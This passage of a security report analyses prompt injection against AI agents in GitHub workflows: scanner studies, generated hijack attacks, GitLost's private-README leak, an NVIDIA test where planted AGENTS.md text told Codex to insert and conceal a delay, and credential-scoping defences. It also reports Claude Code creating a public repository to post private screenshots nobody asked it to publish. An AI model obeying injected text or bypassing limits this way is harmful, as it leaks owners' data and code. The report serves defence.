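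The case for changing the surrounding software is strongest for credentials. If a token isn't on the machine, no prompt can make an agent reveal it, and the owner doesn't have to estimate how often a model will refuse. But software limits can't protect a code review in the same way, because an agent needs no special permission to overlook a flaw and has to read the contributor's text to do its job.

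Restoring the owner's instruction file helps because the agent's software no longer presents the attacker's file as the owner's instructions, though the agent may still see that file as part of the proposed change. In the paired test, this was enough for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to reject the attack. The protection doesn't depend on the software recognising malicious wording or on the model guessing whether an instruction in the owner's file really came from the owner.

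## How many public workflows are exposed

GitInject's live tests covered only five workflows, so they can't show how many projects have built similar ones. In a May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried to find out by analysing thousands of public workflow files for a flaw they call agentic workflow injection. A workflow has this flaw if an outsider's text can reach a language model and, through the model's actions or its answer, change what the workflow does with its own permissions.

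### Tracing an issue through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a scanner that uses taint analysis, an established way of finding security flaws without running a program. The scanner treats anything an outsider can write as tainted and follows it through the program. If tainted text can reach a harmful operation without a check stopping it, the scanner reports a flaw.

In OpenAI's workflow for labelling Codex issues, the trace runs as follows:

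1. A stranger opens an issue, and TaintAWI marks its title and body as tainted.
2. The workflow puts both into the prompt for Codex, so the prompt is tainted too.
3. Codex answers with a list of labels. TaintAWI assumes that a tainted prompt produces a tainted answer.
4. The first job passes the answer to a second job.
5. A script in the second job reads the answer and runs a GitHub command that applies the labels.

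TaintAWI then checks for a guard, such as a rule limiting who can start the agent. This workflow let any GitHub user start the agent, so the path was unguarded.

Step 3 is the main difference from ordinary taint analysis, which follows text as a program copies it from place to place. A model's answer can depend on the issue without repeating any of its words. The assumption that it does depend on the issue is deliberately cautious, since the model may have ignored everything the stranger wanted.

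The example contains both patterns that Wang and colleagues define. In prompt-to-agent injection, the stranger's text reaches an agent with tools, which the agent may misuse. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script acts on that answer.

### Why removing the tools isn't enough

A model with no tools can't run a command or post a comment, which rules out prompt-to-agent injection. But the script that uses the model's answer still has the workflow's permissions.

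GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had this problem. It used GitHub's AI Inference action, which gives the model no tools by default, but the next step pasted the model's summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. As with the pull request titles at Nx, the shell read the inserted text as part of the command. An outsider who influenced the summary's wording could therefore run their own commands, because a quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early and make the shell run the rest.

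GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the shell through an environment variable. The fix did not update copies that projects had already made, and Wang and colleagues found the old version in 93 workflows.

A workflow that passes the model's answer safely can still act on a wrong answer. Google's example workflow for sorting issues on a schedule asked Gemini for issue numbers and the labels to set on each. It checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to an issue Gemini had been asked to sort. A stranger could therefore write an issue that changed the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported it, but more than 100 other workflows had adopted it or a close variant.

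### About 3.7 flaws per 100 workflows

Wang and colleagues collected AI-related actions, mostly from GitHub's Marketplace, and searched for public workflows that called them. They found 13,392 such workflows in 10,792 repositories. TaintAWI flagged 519 of the workflows, and the researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Of these flaws, 343 were previously unknown, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

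Prompt-to-script injection was far more common than prompt-to-agent injection, with 419 cases against 103, and 26 workflows had both. In 86% of the cases, the stranger's text came from an issue's title or body.

The overall rate is 496 ÷ 13,392, or about 3.7 exploitable workflows per 100. That average hides large differences between actions:

| Action | Workflows that call it | Judged exploitable | Per 100 |
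|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49 |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 13 |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9 |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |

The action with the fewest abilities has by far the highest rate. Claude Code Action and Codex Action have the lowest rates, and they are the only two in the table that check who started the run. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues could analyse, only 21 let an owner control who may call them. About 300 of the 1,033 don't use a language model, but excluding them raises the share to only about 3%.

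Few workflow authors add effective guards of their own. TaintAWI found 881 workflows with an open path before it took guards into account, and guards blocked that path in 362 of them. The action's built-in check was effective in 335 of those 362 workflows, while only 56 had an effective condition written by the workflow's author. This is good evidence for building the check into the action.

#### What "exploitable" means here

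The 95.6% is how often the researchers agreed with their scanner. It doesn't measure how often a model would follow a stranger's instructions. In GitInject's live runs, that rate depended heavily on the model and on where the instructions appeared.

An exploitable workflow doesn't necessarily contain a secret worth stealing. In GitHub's old summary template, the job had no stored secret, and its GITHUB_TOKEN could edit issues but only read the code. An attacker who ran commands there would have gained little directly. Before GitHub restricted the cache in June, though, the attacker could have tried to poison it, as someone probably did at Cline. In the Codex workflow, the prompt-to-script path led only to a wrong label. Wang and colleagues count both cases as exploitable. Credentials are most at risk in the 307 of their 496 cases where they found a path to shell commands or an agent's tools.

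Some of the workflows may not be in use. The researchers prioritized 187 of the 343 new flaws because the repository had at least one GitHub star or the workflow had run successfully at least once. The other 156 apparently met neither condition.

Of those 187, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to provide a private channel. They formally reported the other 85. Most maintainers had not answered by the time of publication, but the researchers had received 26 answers, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

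#### What the scanner missed

Nobody has a complete list of vulnerable workflows, so the share that TaintAWI found is unknown. Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the about 5,800 alerts that four other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real flaws. At the same rate, the full set would include nearly 190 flaws that TaintAWI missed, although some may be counted more than once because several tools may have flagged the same workflow. This estimate excludes flaws that every tool missed.

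TaintAWI also looks for outsiders' text where the workflow file passes it to the model. Wang and colleagues advise owners to pass only the issue number and let the agent fetch the text through a restricted command. The scanner would find no tainted prompt in such a workflow, but the model still reads the outsider's text, as it did in Aikido's tests of Claude Code Action.

The study also excludes flaws inside the actions. The low rate for Claude Code Action depends on its permission check, which any GitHub App could bypass in agent mode until January 2026.

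The share of workflows that a stranger's text can influence is therefore probably higher than 3.7%, but the share that would give a stranger a valuable credential could easily be lower.

### Attacks generated for each workflow

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to hijack the workflows. Their system, JAW, attacks only private copies of repositories, which hold fake secrets. Guan, who published the April disclosures under the same title, is a co-author of the paper.

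JAW first identifies which events an outsider can use to start the agent and what they must contain, such as a mention of the agent's name. It then runs the workflow with markers in the outsider's text, which show where the text ends up in the prompt and what warnings surround it. It tests what the agent can do by sending commands directly to the agent's software, bypassing the model. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses these results to write an attack and revises it after each failure. A theft counts only if a fake secret appears somewhere an attacker could read it, either in plain text or in a form that JAW can decode.

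JAW's success depended heavily on information about the workflow. In a trial of nine combinations of action and model, covering three actions, JAW succeeded against all nine, needing between two and six attempts on average. It succeeded against only one when the researchers withheld its information about the workflow, including the conditions for starting the agent. An attacker can get much of that information from a public workflow file and the action's published code. Two general methods for attacking language models worked only against the action with weak software limits. The newest models in the trial were from 2025, and later ones may take more attempts.

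Fendley and colleagues applied JAW to 112,568 GitHub workflows from repositories active as of March 2026 and report that 4,174 can be hijacked. They also found that 8 of 9,154 templates for n8n, a separate automation service, were vulnerable.

By coincidence, 4,174 out of 112,568 is also 3.7%, but the two rates cover different sets of workflows. Wang and colleagues counted only workflows that call an AI-related action. Fendley and colleagues collected workflows of every kind and don't say how many of the 112,568 run an agent, so their results don't give a rate for agentic workflows.

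Fendley and colleagues also give the attacker more options. Wang and colleagues require that an outsider can start the run. Fendley and colleagues also include runs that a maintainer starts after looking at a stranger's text, if the stranger has hidden instructions in the text or can change it before the agent reads it. A workflow that keeps Claude Code Action's permission check can therefore be hijackable by Fendley and colleagues' definition but safe by Wang and colleagues'. This may explain much of the gap between the two counts, 496 and 4,174.

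### What ordinary scanners find

Many projects already scan their workflow files for security problems. Fares and colleagues compared nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They sorted the scanners' rules into ten kinds of weakness, including excessive permissions, shell injection and actions not pinned to a commit. None of the ten covers what reaches an agent's prompt.

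The scanners also vary in how well they find the weaknesses they cover. Fares and colleagues labelled 54 workflows by hand and compared two general scanners, zizmor and poutine, on the seven kinds of weakness that both look for. Zizmor found 59% of the weaknesses and poutine found 11%, but only 23% of zizmor's reports were correct, compared with 57% of poutine's. They recommend combining tools, since no scanner did well on everything.

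An ordinary scanner may still catch some prompt-to-script flaws by accident. Zizmor has a broad rule against pasting values into shell commands, so it would probably have flagged GitHub's old summary template, which did this with a model-written summary. That rule would not apply to the Codex workflow, where the script receives the model's answer through an environment variable.

Wang and colleagues tested four tools on the agentic workflows, including Aikido's search rules and GitHub's CodeQL. Each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but found only 66 to 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws, and none detected a prompt-to-script path. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 flaws came from its own reports. The researchers had also configured CodeQL and one other tool to recognise which inputs are prompts, but not to account for a stranger's influence on a model's answer. Even among the 103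 prompt-to-agent flaws, the best of the four tools found only 78.

Newer tools cover part of this gap. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* flags outsiders' text placed directly in an agent's prompt, the simplest form of prompt-to-agent injection. Trail of Bits' *agentic actions auditor* also follows text that reaches the prompt through environment variables. GitHub added a prompt injection check to CodeQL in July 2026 (*CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*, 2026), but GitHub lists it for JavaScript and TypeScript programs, not for workflow files.

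### How many workflows run an agent

Counts of the public workflows that use Claude Code Action vary widely. Wang and colleagues found 5,212, Wiz counted over 12,000, and Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 in a September code search. Adoption grew during 2026, but the searches also differed. For instance, Wang and colleagues excluded forks and counted only files that call the action.

The 3.7% rate and the rate for Claude Code Action alone can't reliably predict how many of the 30,300 workflows in the largest count are exploitable, because the newer workflows may be built differently. The first rate would give about 1,100 and the second about 76.

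*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure of adoption because it selected repositories without regard to agent use. In early October 2026, the study examined about 196,000 public repositories with at least 300 commits and recent activity. Of these, 6,345 had a workflow that ran or set up an agent at some point, and 4,598 (2.3%) still had one. Repositories less than a year old were more likely to have ever had one (7.9%) than older repositories (2.6%).

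They also found that counting by action name misses a growing share of agents. In the second quarter of 2025, 74% of new agentic workflows used a vendor's action, compared with 42% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the others started the agent with a shell command or used GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for generating such workflows from a written description. Wang and colleagues built their collection by searching for action names, so it largely leaves out these workflows.

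Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agentic workflows that start from an issue or comment restrict who can start them, but only 19% explicitly set the token's permissions. Of the 327 agentic workflows that used pull_request_target, 45% did not restrict who could start them. GitHub's new default block on that trigger should stop many of these. The researchers inferred the restrictions from the workflow files and warn against using them to judge whether a workflow is secure.

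Fendley and colleagues' total of 4,174 hijackable workflows is harder to interpret alongside the count by Ogenrwot and colleagues, who found 9,265 agentic workflows, or about 5 for every 100 repositories. At that rate, the 55,684 repositories Fendley and colleagues studied would contain only about 2,600 agentic workflows, hijackable or not. Small, new projects may account for some of the difference, since Ogenrwot and colleagues excluded repositories with fewer than 300 commits. The two groups may also have counted different things as agents.

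These studies cover only public repositories, and nobody has published a comparable count for private ones. Strangers can't normally open issues in a private repository, so a smaller share of those workflows is probably exposed to them directly. But an agent there can still read text from outside, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted into an issue.

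## Scoping secrets per job: keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An owner who wants an agent to answer strangers can't keep their text away from it, and no model reliably ignores every injected instruction, but the owner can limit which credentials the agent can reach. GitHub and OpenAI have both published designs for doing this. GitHub's design keeps the agent's job from writing to the repository and puts the model key in a separate container. OpenAI's design leaves the model key on the same machine as the agent but removes the agent's means of reading it.

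### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows has been in public preview since 11 June 2026, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*. Its compiler turns an owner's written description into a workflow and pins actions to commit hashes. In strict mode, it also rejects any request for write permissions or unrestricted network access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers assume an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't".

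GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run. If the task is to label a new issue, they work like this:

1. The workflow checks whether the person who triggered the run may start the agent. It then cleans the issue's text, for instance by removing web addresses that aren't on an approved list.
2. The agent starts in a container, a closed-off part of the runner, with permission only to read from GitHub.
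3. The agent proposes a label. The workflow saves the proposal to a file without changing the issue.
4. In a separate job, a second model checks the proposal for leaked secrets, malicious code and other signs of an attack. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
5. A final job with permission to edit issues applies the label, provided that the owner allowed labelling and the agent has not exceeded its limit on changes.

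The agent still has to call a model, so the workflow starts a proxy in another container to hold the model provider's key. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. A third container holds the credentials for any MCP servers, and a firewall lets the agent connect only to approved domains.

This design should keep an attacker who fully controls the agent from reading the model key or changing the repository directly. That assumes the operating system, container software and trusted containers have no exploitable flaws, and that the owner has set the permissions correctly. GitHub excludes covert channels, which carry information through something not meant for messages. Meged's leak through Hugging Face download counts was close to a covert channel, and a firewall that allowed Hugging Face would have let the requests through.

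The container can't hide everything on the runner, because a coding agent needs the compilers and other programs there. GitHub lets the agent see much of the machine's file system, mostly read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones. The documentation says the home and temporary folders remain writable in this mode, so the agent could reach a login file that an earlier step saved there unless GitHub covers that folder. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness.

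#### GitLost: private text in a permitted comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, an attack on an agentic workflow. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read the organisation's private repositories and answered in a public comment. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up request from a sales executive, and the agent posted a private repository's README file in its answer.

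Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories. Copilot, the agent in this workflow, followed the injected instruction when Noma put "Additionally" in front of it but refused it without that word.

The agent used access and an output that the owner had allowed; Noma didn't steal a credential. A filter can recognise a GitHub token by its format, but not a private README, which looks like any other text. A GITHUB_TOKEN covers only one repository, so the workflow must have had a broader credential.

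SecurityWeek calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights mainly blames excessive permissions. Expert Insights' description fits better, because the attack fails if the agent can read only the public repository it works in. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's claim that no code change can fix the flaw. This may be true of the model's tendency to follow injected text, but an owner can still remove the agent's access to private repositories.

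GitHub also offers a filter that limits what an agent can see, based on the content author's relationship to the project and whether trusted people have vetted the content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents this as an addition to the agents' own filtering of malicious wording, which attackers learn to evade by rephrasing. The filter suits an agent that works for the project's own team, but an agent that sorts strangers' issues needs to see the text that a strict filter would hide.

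### Codex Action

OpenAI's Codex Action also uses a proxy, but the proxy runs on the same machine as Codex. The action gives the OpenAI key to the proxy, which adds it to permitted requests and rejects the rest. Codex can therefore call the model without having the key.

A program with administrator rights could still read the key from the proxy's memory. The action's `safety-strategy` setting is meant to prevent this. The default, `drop-sudo`, removes access to `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, before Codex starts. According to OpenAI's *codex action*, the change lasts for the rest of the job. The `unprivileged-user` option runs Codex under a separate account with few rights, which an owner can set up on the project's own runner.

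OpenAI says developers are often surprised that Codex can expose the key even with read-only access and no network connection, if `sudo` is available.

The action protects only the OpenAI key, and only if no earlier step has left Codex another way to gain administrator rights. It doesn't hide other credentials in files that Codex can read. Two attacks exposed GitHub tokens without needing the OpenAI key. Isbarov and colleagues stole a GITHUB_TOKEN from a file that Codex could read, and Meged's attack in August let one Codex run write instructions for the next.

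OpenAI has since added permission profiles, now in beta, that let an owner set more specific limits on Codex. It still advises owners to keep `drop-sudo` or a separate account when they use these profiles.

The proxy can also keep running after the agent's task ends. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions*, notes that later steps can use it to start Codex again. This is convenient, but a later step may be working with files that a hijacked agent has changed, so OpenAI's advice to run Codex last in the job is safer.

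### Rewriting one workflow

The same ideas apply to an ordinary workflow, such as one for a project that publishes a package on npm and hosts its website on AWS. When a maintainer adds a "release" label to a pull request, the workflow starts a single job. In that job, an agent reviews the change and comments on it, then the remaining steps build the package, publish it and update the website.

The workflow sets every secret at the top of the file, so every step receives them all. It also gives the GITHUB_TOKEN broad write access.

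| Credential | Intended use | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Run the reviewing agent | Run up charges |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Post the review | Change code or releases until the job ends |
| npm token | Publish the package | Publish malware to its users |
| AWS keys | Update the website | Use anything else the keys allow |

If a stranger takes control of the agent through text they contributed to the pull request, they can use it to read all four credentials.

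#### Give each secret only to the step that uses it

The first change moves the npm token to the publishing step, the AWS keys to the website step and the model key to the review step. This removes the npm and AWS credentials from the agent's environment variables, which prevents the simplest way of stealing them.

Limiting a secret to one step is a weak boundary because the steps in a job share a machine. The runner already holds the job's secrets in memory while the agent runs, and the tj-actions attacker stole secrets from runner memory. Removing the agent's administrator rights makes this harder, but the agent can also change the build script. When the publishing step runs that script with the npm token, any malicious code the agent added gets the token.

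A hijacked agent can therefore still reach all four credentials, though some now take more work. Running the agent last would keep it from changing the build, but earlier steps might have left credentials in files. The review would also come too late to stop a bad release.

#### Make the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only

Next, the author limits the GITHUB_TOKEN to reading code and commenting on pull requests. A workflow can set these permissions for all its jobs or for one job, but not for a single step. The agent's job posts the review, so the whole job has to keep the comment permission for now.

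A hijacked agent can no longer use this token to push code or alter a release. It can still read the repository, post comments and reach the model, npm and AWS credentials. If the repository is private, an agent that can also comment publicly could leak the code.

#### Split review, build and publish into separate jobs

The author now divides the work so that the agent's machine never receives the publishing credentials.

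| Job | Work | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The agent reads the change and writes a review | Model key, read-only GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Comment | A script posts the review | GITHUB_TOKEN that can comment |
| Build | The project's scripts test and package the code | Read-only GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Publish | A script uploads the package and website | npm token, AWS keys |

Putting the publishing step in a separate job limits a hijacked agent more than any other change in this rewrite. GitHub-hosted runners give each job a new machine, so the agent can't inspect the publishing job's memory or edit its files. It can still reach the model key and the code, and it can choose the wording of the review.

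The separation works only if the build job gets its code from the repository, not the agent's machine. If the review job passed its folder to the build job, the agent could again alter the package. The comment script also has to handle the review as plain data, never as part of a shell command. If the project ran all four jobs on its own runner, they might share a machine.

The npm token and AWS keys are still repository secrets, however, so anyone who can push a branch can add a workflow that requests them, as the GhostAction attacker did.

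#### Put the publishing secrets behind an approval

The author moves those secrets to an environment called "release". GitHub then gives them only to a job that names this environment, runs from the main branch, and has a maintainer's approval.

The branch rule also means that the release has to move to a second workflow, which starts after the merge. GitHub checks the rule against the reference that the run uses. For a `pull_request` run, that is a temporary merge of the proposed change rather than the main branch, so the publishing job would never receive its secrets. Releasing after the merge is better in any case, because nobody should publish a change before deciding whether to accept it.

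For a `pull_request_target` run, GitHub checks the branch rule against the default branch. A carelessly written workflow with that trigger could therefore satisfy the rule, leaving the approval as the only protection for the secrets.

The reviewing agent can reach the same things as before. The approval protects against someone who obtains a token that can push code, since a new workflow that uses these secrets will wait until a maintainer responds. It doesn't protect an npm token that someone has already copied, because that person can publish without using GitHub.

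npm's staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, covers that case. npm holds each new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. The owner has to turn this on.

#### Replace stored tokens with OIDC

With trusted publishing, a package owner doesn't need to create an npm token. The owner tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. The publishing job then requests an OIDC token from GitHub and presents it to npm, which checks the signature and the workflow's identity before accepting the release.

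AWS can likewise exchange an OIDC token for a temporary login. The owner should restrict this login to the "release" environment and the website's files. If the login can create accounts or keys, an attacker could use it to gain lasting access, as the wfx-loot stealer tried to do.

The owner also has to revoke the old npm token and AWS keys. Cline had set up OIDC but left token publishing enabled, so the exposed token still worked.

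Only the publishing job should have permission to request an OIDC token, because someone who steals the credentials for requesting one can use them from another machine. With that restriction, the agent has the same access as before, but the project no longer stores a publishing credential that an attacker could find later. GitHub ranks removing long-lived credentials above every other measure against these attacks.

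An OIDC token proves which workflow is running but not that the code is safe, so npm would accept a malicious change that a maintainer had merged into the main branch.

#### Stop the release from restoring shared caches

Separate jobs did not protect Cline, because its agent's workflow and its publishing workflow shared a cache. In the rewritten project, the reviewing agent runs on pull requests and can't save files to the main branch's cache. If the project later adds an agent that runs nightly on the main branch, that agent could save files there.

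The author therefore removes the caching step from the release workflow, which now downloads its dependencies on every run. GitHub has also released the `cache-mode` setting it had proposed, which it says lets an owner limit cache access for a workflow or a single job. The author can use this setting to deny the agent cache access as well.

A hijacked agent can now use the model key, read the repository and write a misleading review, but it has no direct route to the publishing job.

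### What scoping leaves in reach

#### The model key

Every agent that calls a hosted model needs a way to pay for the calls. A proxy can hide the key from the agent, but the agent still needs access to the proxy. GitHub warns that its proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the key but can spend the owner's money during the run.

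If an agent answers public issues, an attacker can simply ask it to do unrelated work and may not need to inject hidden instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a project that has nothing to do with cryptocurrency but suddenly receives many issues about mining Bitcoin. Giving each workflow its own key with a spending limit would cap the loss and make its source easier to find.

GitHub's own agents no longer need a stored credential. Running Copilot in a pipeline used to require a personal access token, but GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that the job's GITHUB_TOKEN could be used instead. GitHub (2026) extended this in July to workflows that start Copilot's command-line program directly. For organisation-owned repositories, GitHub bills the organisation for model use.

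This is a considerable improvement, because a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN is much less useful than a stolen personal access token. Workflows that use models directly from Anthropic or OpenAI still need a key from that provider.

#### The agent's output

The comment job has to post what the agent wrote, and the agent may have written what an attacker wanted. A script can check the output's length and format, but not whether the review is honest.

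GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a second model to check for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the workflow applies any changes. This model has no write permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it gains little beyond its approval. But it normally comes from the same provider as the agent and reads text that the attacker may have influenced, so wording that deceives the agent might also deceive it. An owner can add conventional scanners, which don't follow instructions but detect only predefined patterns.

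A project should not treat the agent's approval as permission to publish. If a script merged every pull request that the agent approved, an attacker who controlled the agent could get code into the release without obtaining a credential. In the rewritten workflow, the agent's review is only advice, and a maintainer decides whether to merge.

#### Code that people merge

An agent that writes code can affect a release in the same way. NVIDIA tested this with a malicious library that checked whether Codex was running. If it was, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to Go programs and not to mention the delay in its commit messages or pull request descriptions. Comments in the code were meant to stop AI tools from mentioning the delay when summarising the change.

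A maintainer who relied on the summary instead of reading the changed lines could miss the five-minute delay. A real attacker would choose something less obvious. After the merge, the release workflow would build the code, prove its identity to npm and publish the package with genuine provenance.

Projects can at least keep an agent's unreviewed code away from secrets. Khan points out that GitHub runs Dependabot's pull requests with restricted permissions but did not do the same for Copilot's. Treating an agent's pull request like an outside contributor's would protect the secrets until someone merged it. After that, their safety would depend on whoever reviewed the code.

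### What the separation costs

The rewritten project has two workflow files instead of one, and someone has to keep its settings on GitHub, npm and AWS consistent. If a maintainer renames the release workflow, npm will reject the next release until the owner updates the npm settings. That is annoying, but safer than storing a token that anyone can use from anywhere.

Builds also take longer, because each job has to start a machine and copy the code, and the release has to download its dependencies without a cache, which added a few minutes for Cline. The delay hardly matters for a project that releases once a week, but it may matter more for one that publishes a preview after every change. Such a project could keep caching for the tests and turn it off only for publishing.

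Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its work. With `drop-sudo`, no later step in the job can install system software that needs administrator rights. An agent with no credentials can't test code against a real cloud service. GitInject's full set of defences seemed to make the agents less useful. An owner can use a separate job to run tests that need credentials and give the agent the results, but the agent then has to wait for each result.

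Approvals are harder to assess. A maintainer who receives many requests may start approving them by habit, as Khan predicted for Copilot's workflow runs. The rewritten project requires one approval per release instead of one per pull request, so maintainers have more time to review each one. Even a careless approver might notice a request that arrives when nobody has planned a release.

What the approver sees also matters. GitHub's request shows the waiting run, so the maintainer has to look up which changes it would publish. Staged publishing lets the maintainer inspect the package itself. Either approval helps less when a project has one maintainer, because the same person merges and approves, but npm also requires a second login factor, which still stops someone who has stolen only a token.

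GitHub Agentic Workflows saves owners from writing the separate jobs by hand. Owners still have to choose what the agent may read and which outputs to allow, and GitLost succeeded because of those choices.

### GitHub's plans for narrower secrets and network limits

Part of this rewrite compensates for broad defaults in GitHub Actions. In March 2026, GitHub published a plan with target dates for narrowing them.

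| Planned change | Target for first release | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | 3–6 months | Apparently still planned |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | 3–6 months | Apparently still planned |
| Rules on who and what can start workflows | 3–6 months | In public preview since June |
| A lockfile that fixes the version of every action | 3–6 months | Preview in October, then general release |
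| Firewall for GitHub's runners | 6–9 months | Technical preview that logs traffic |

The plan to tie secrets to workflows would help most against stolen write tokens. GitHub would withhold a secret from any workflow that the owner hadn't chosen or that someone had modified. Owners could get much of an environment's protection without requiring a person to approve each run. But the plan doesn't mention limiting a secret to one step, so an agent in the same job could presumably still reach it.

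Write access to a GitHub repository currently lets a collaborator manage its secrets as well as use them in workflows. GitHub intends to make managing secrets a separate permission, reserved for administrators and people with a special role.

GitHub included neither change in its summer list of completed work. Lockfiles arrived later than planned. Griffiths (2026), who works for GitHub, reported their public preview on 19 October, and GitHub has since made them generally available. Lockfiles also pin the versions of actions called by other actions, the route the tj-actions attacker used to get in, but they don't affect what an agent reads.

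GitHub's planned firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with administrator rights inside the machine couldn't turn it off. By contrast, Depot's *GitHub Actions*, the documentation of a company that rents out runners, warns that any program with administrator rights can change Depot's network filter. Owners could use GitHub's firewall to restrict destinations and types of request. Until it can block traffic, an owner who wants to restrict an agent's connections has to use another product, such as GitHub Agentic Workflows, which has its own firewall.

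Blocking outbound traffic helps against code that sends secrets to an attacker's server, as the wfx-loot stealer did, but it would not have stopped Guan, who collected Copilot's credentials through GitHub.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose data while trying to complete a legitimate task. In the closest documented case, agents run by developers, not in a pipeline, leaked images rather than credentials. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the security company Glow Labs found images from more than 300 organisations, including customers' billing records.

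The developers had asked their agents to show that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts images for pull requests only through a web browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's own username, where the company's security team was unlikely to see it.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test project. Claude couldn't attach screenshots from the private repository, so it created a public one for them, though nobody had given it malicious instructions. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

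These agents could publish the images because they were using developers' GitHub accounts, which can create public repositories. A GITHUB_TOKEN can't create a repository under a developer's account, so an agent with only that token couldn't have used this workaround. It could still have put a private screenshot in a public comment if its job had permission to read the screenshot and post the comment.
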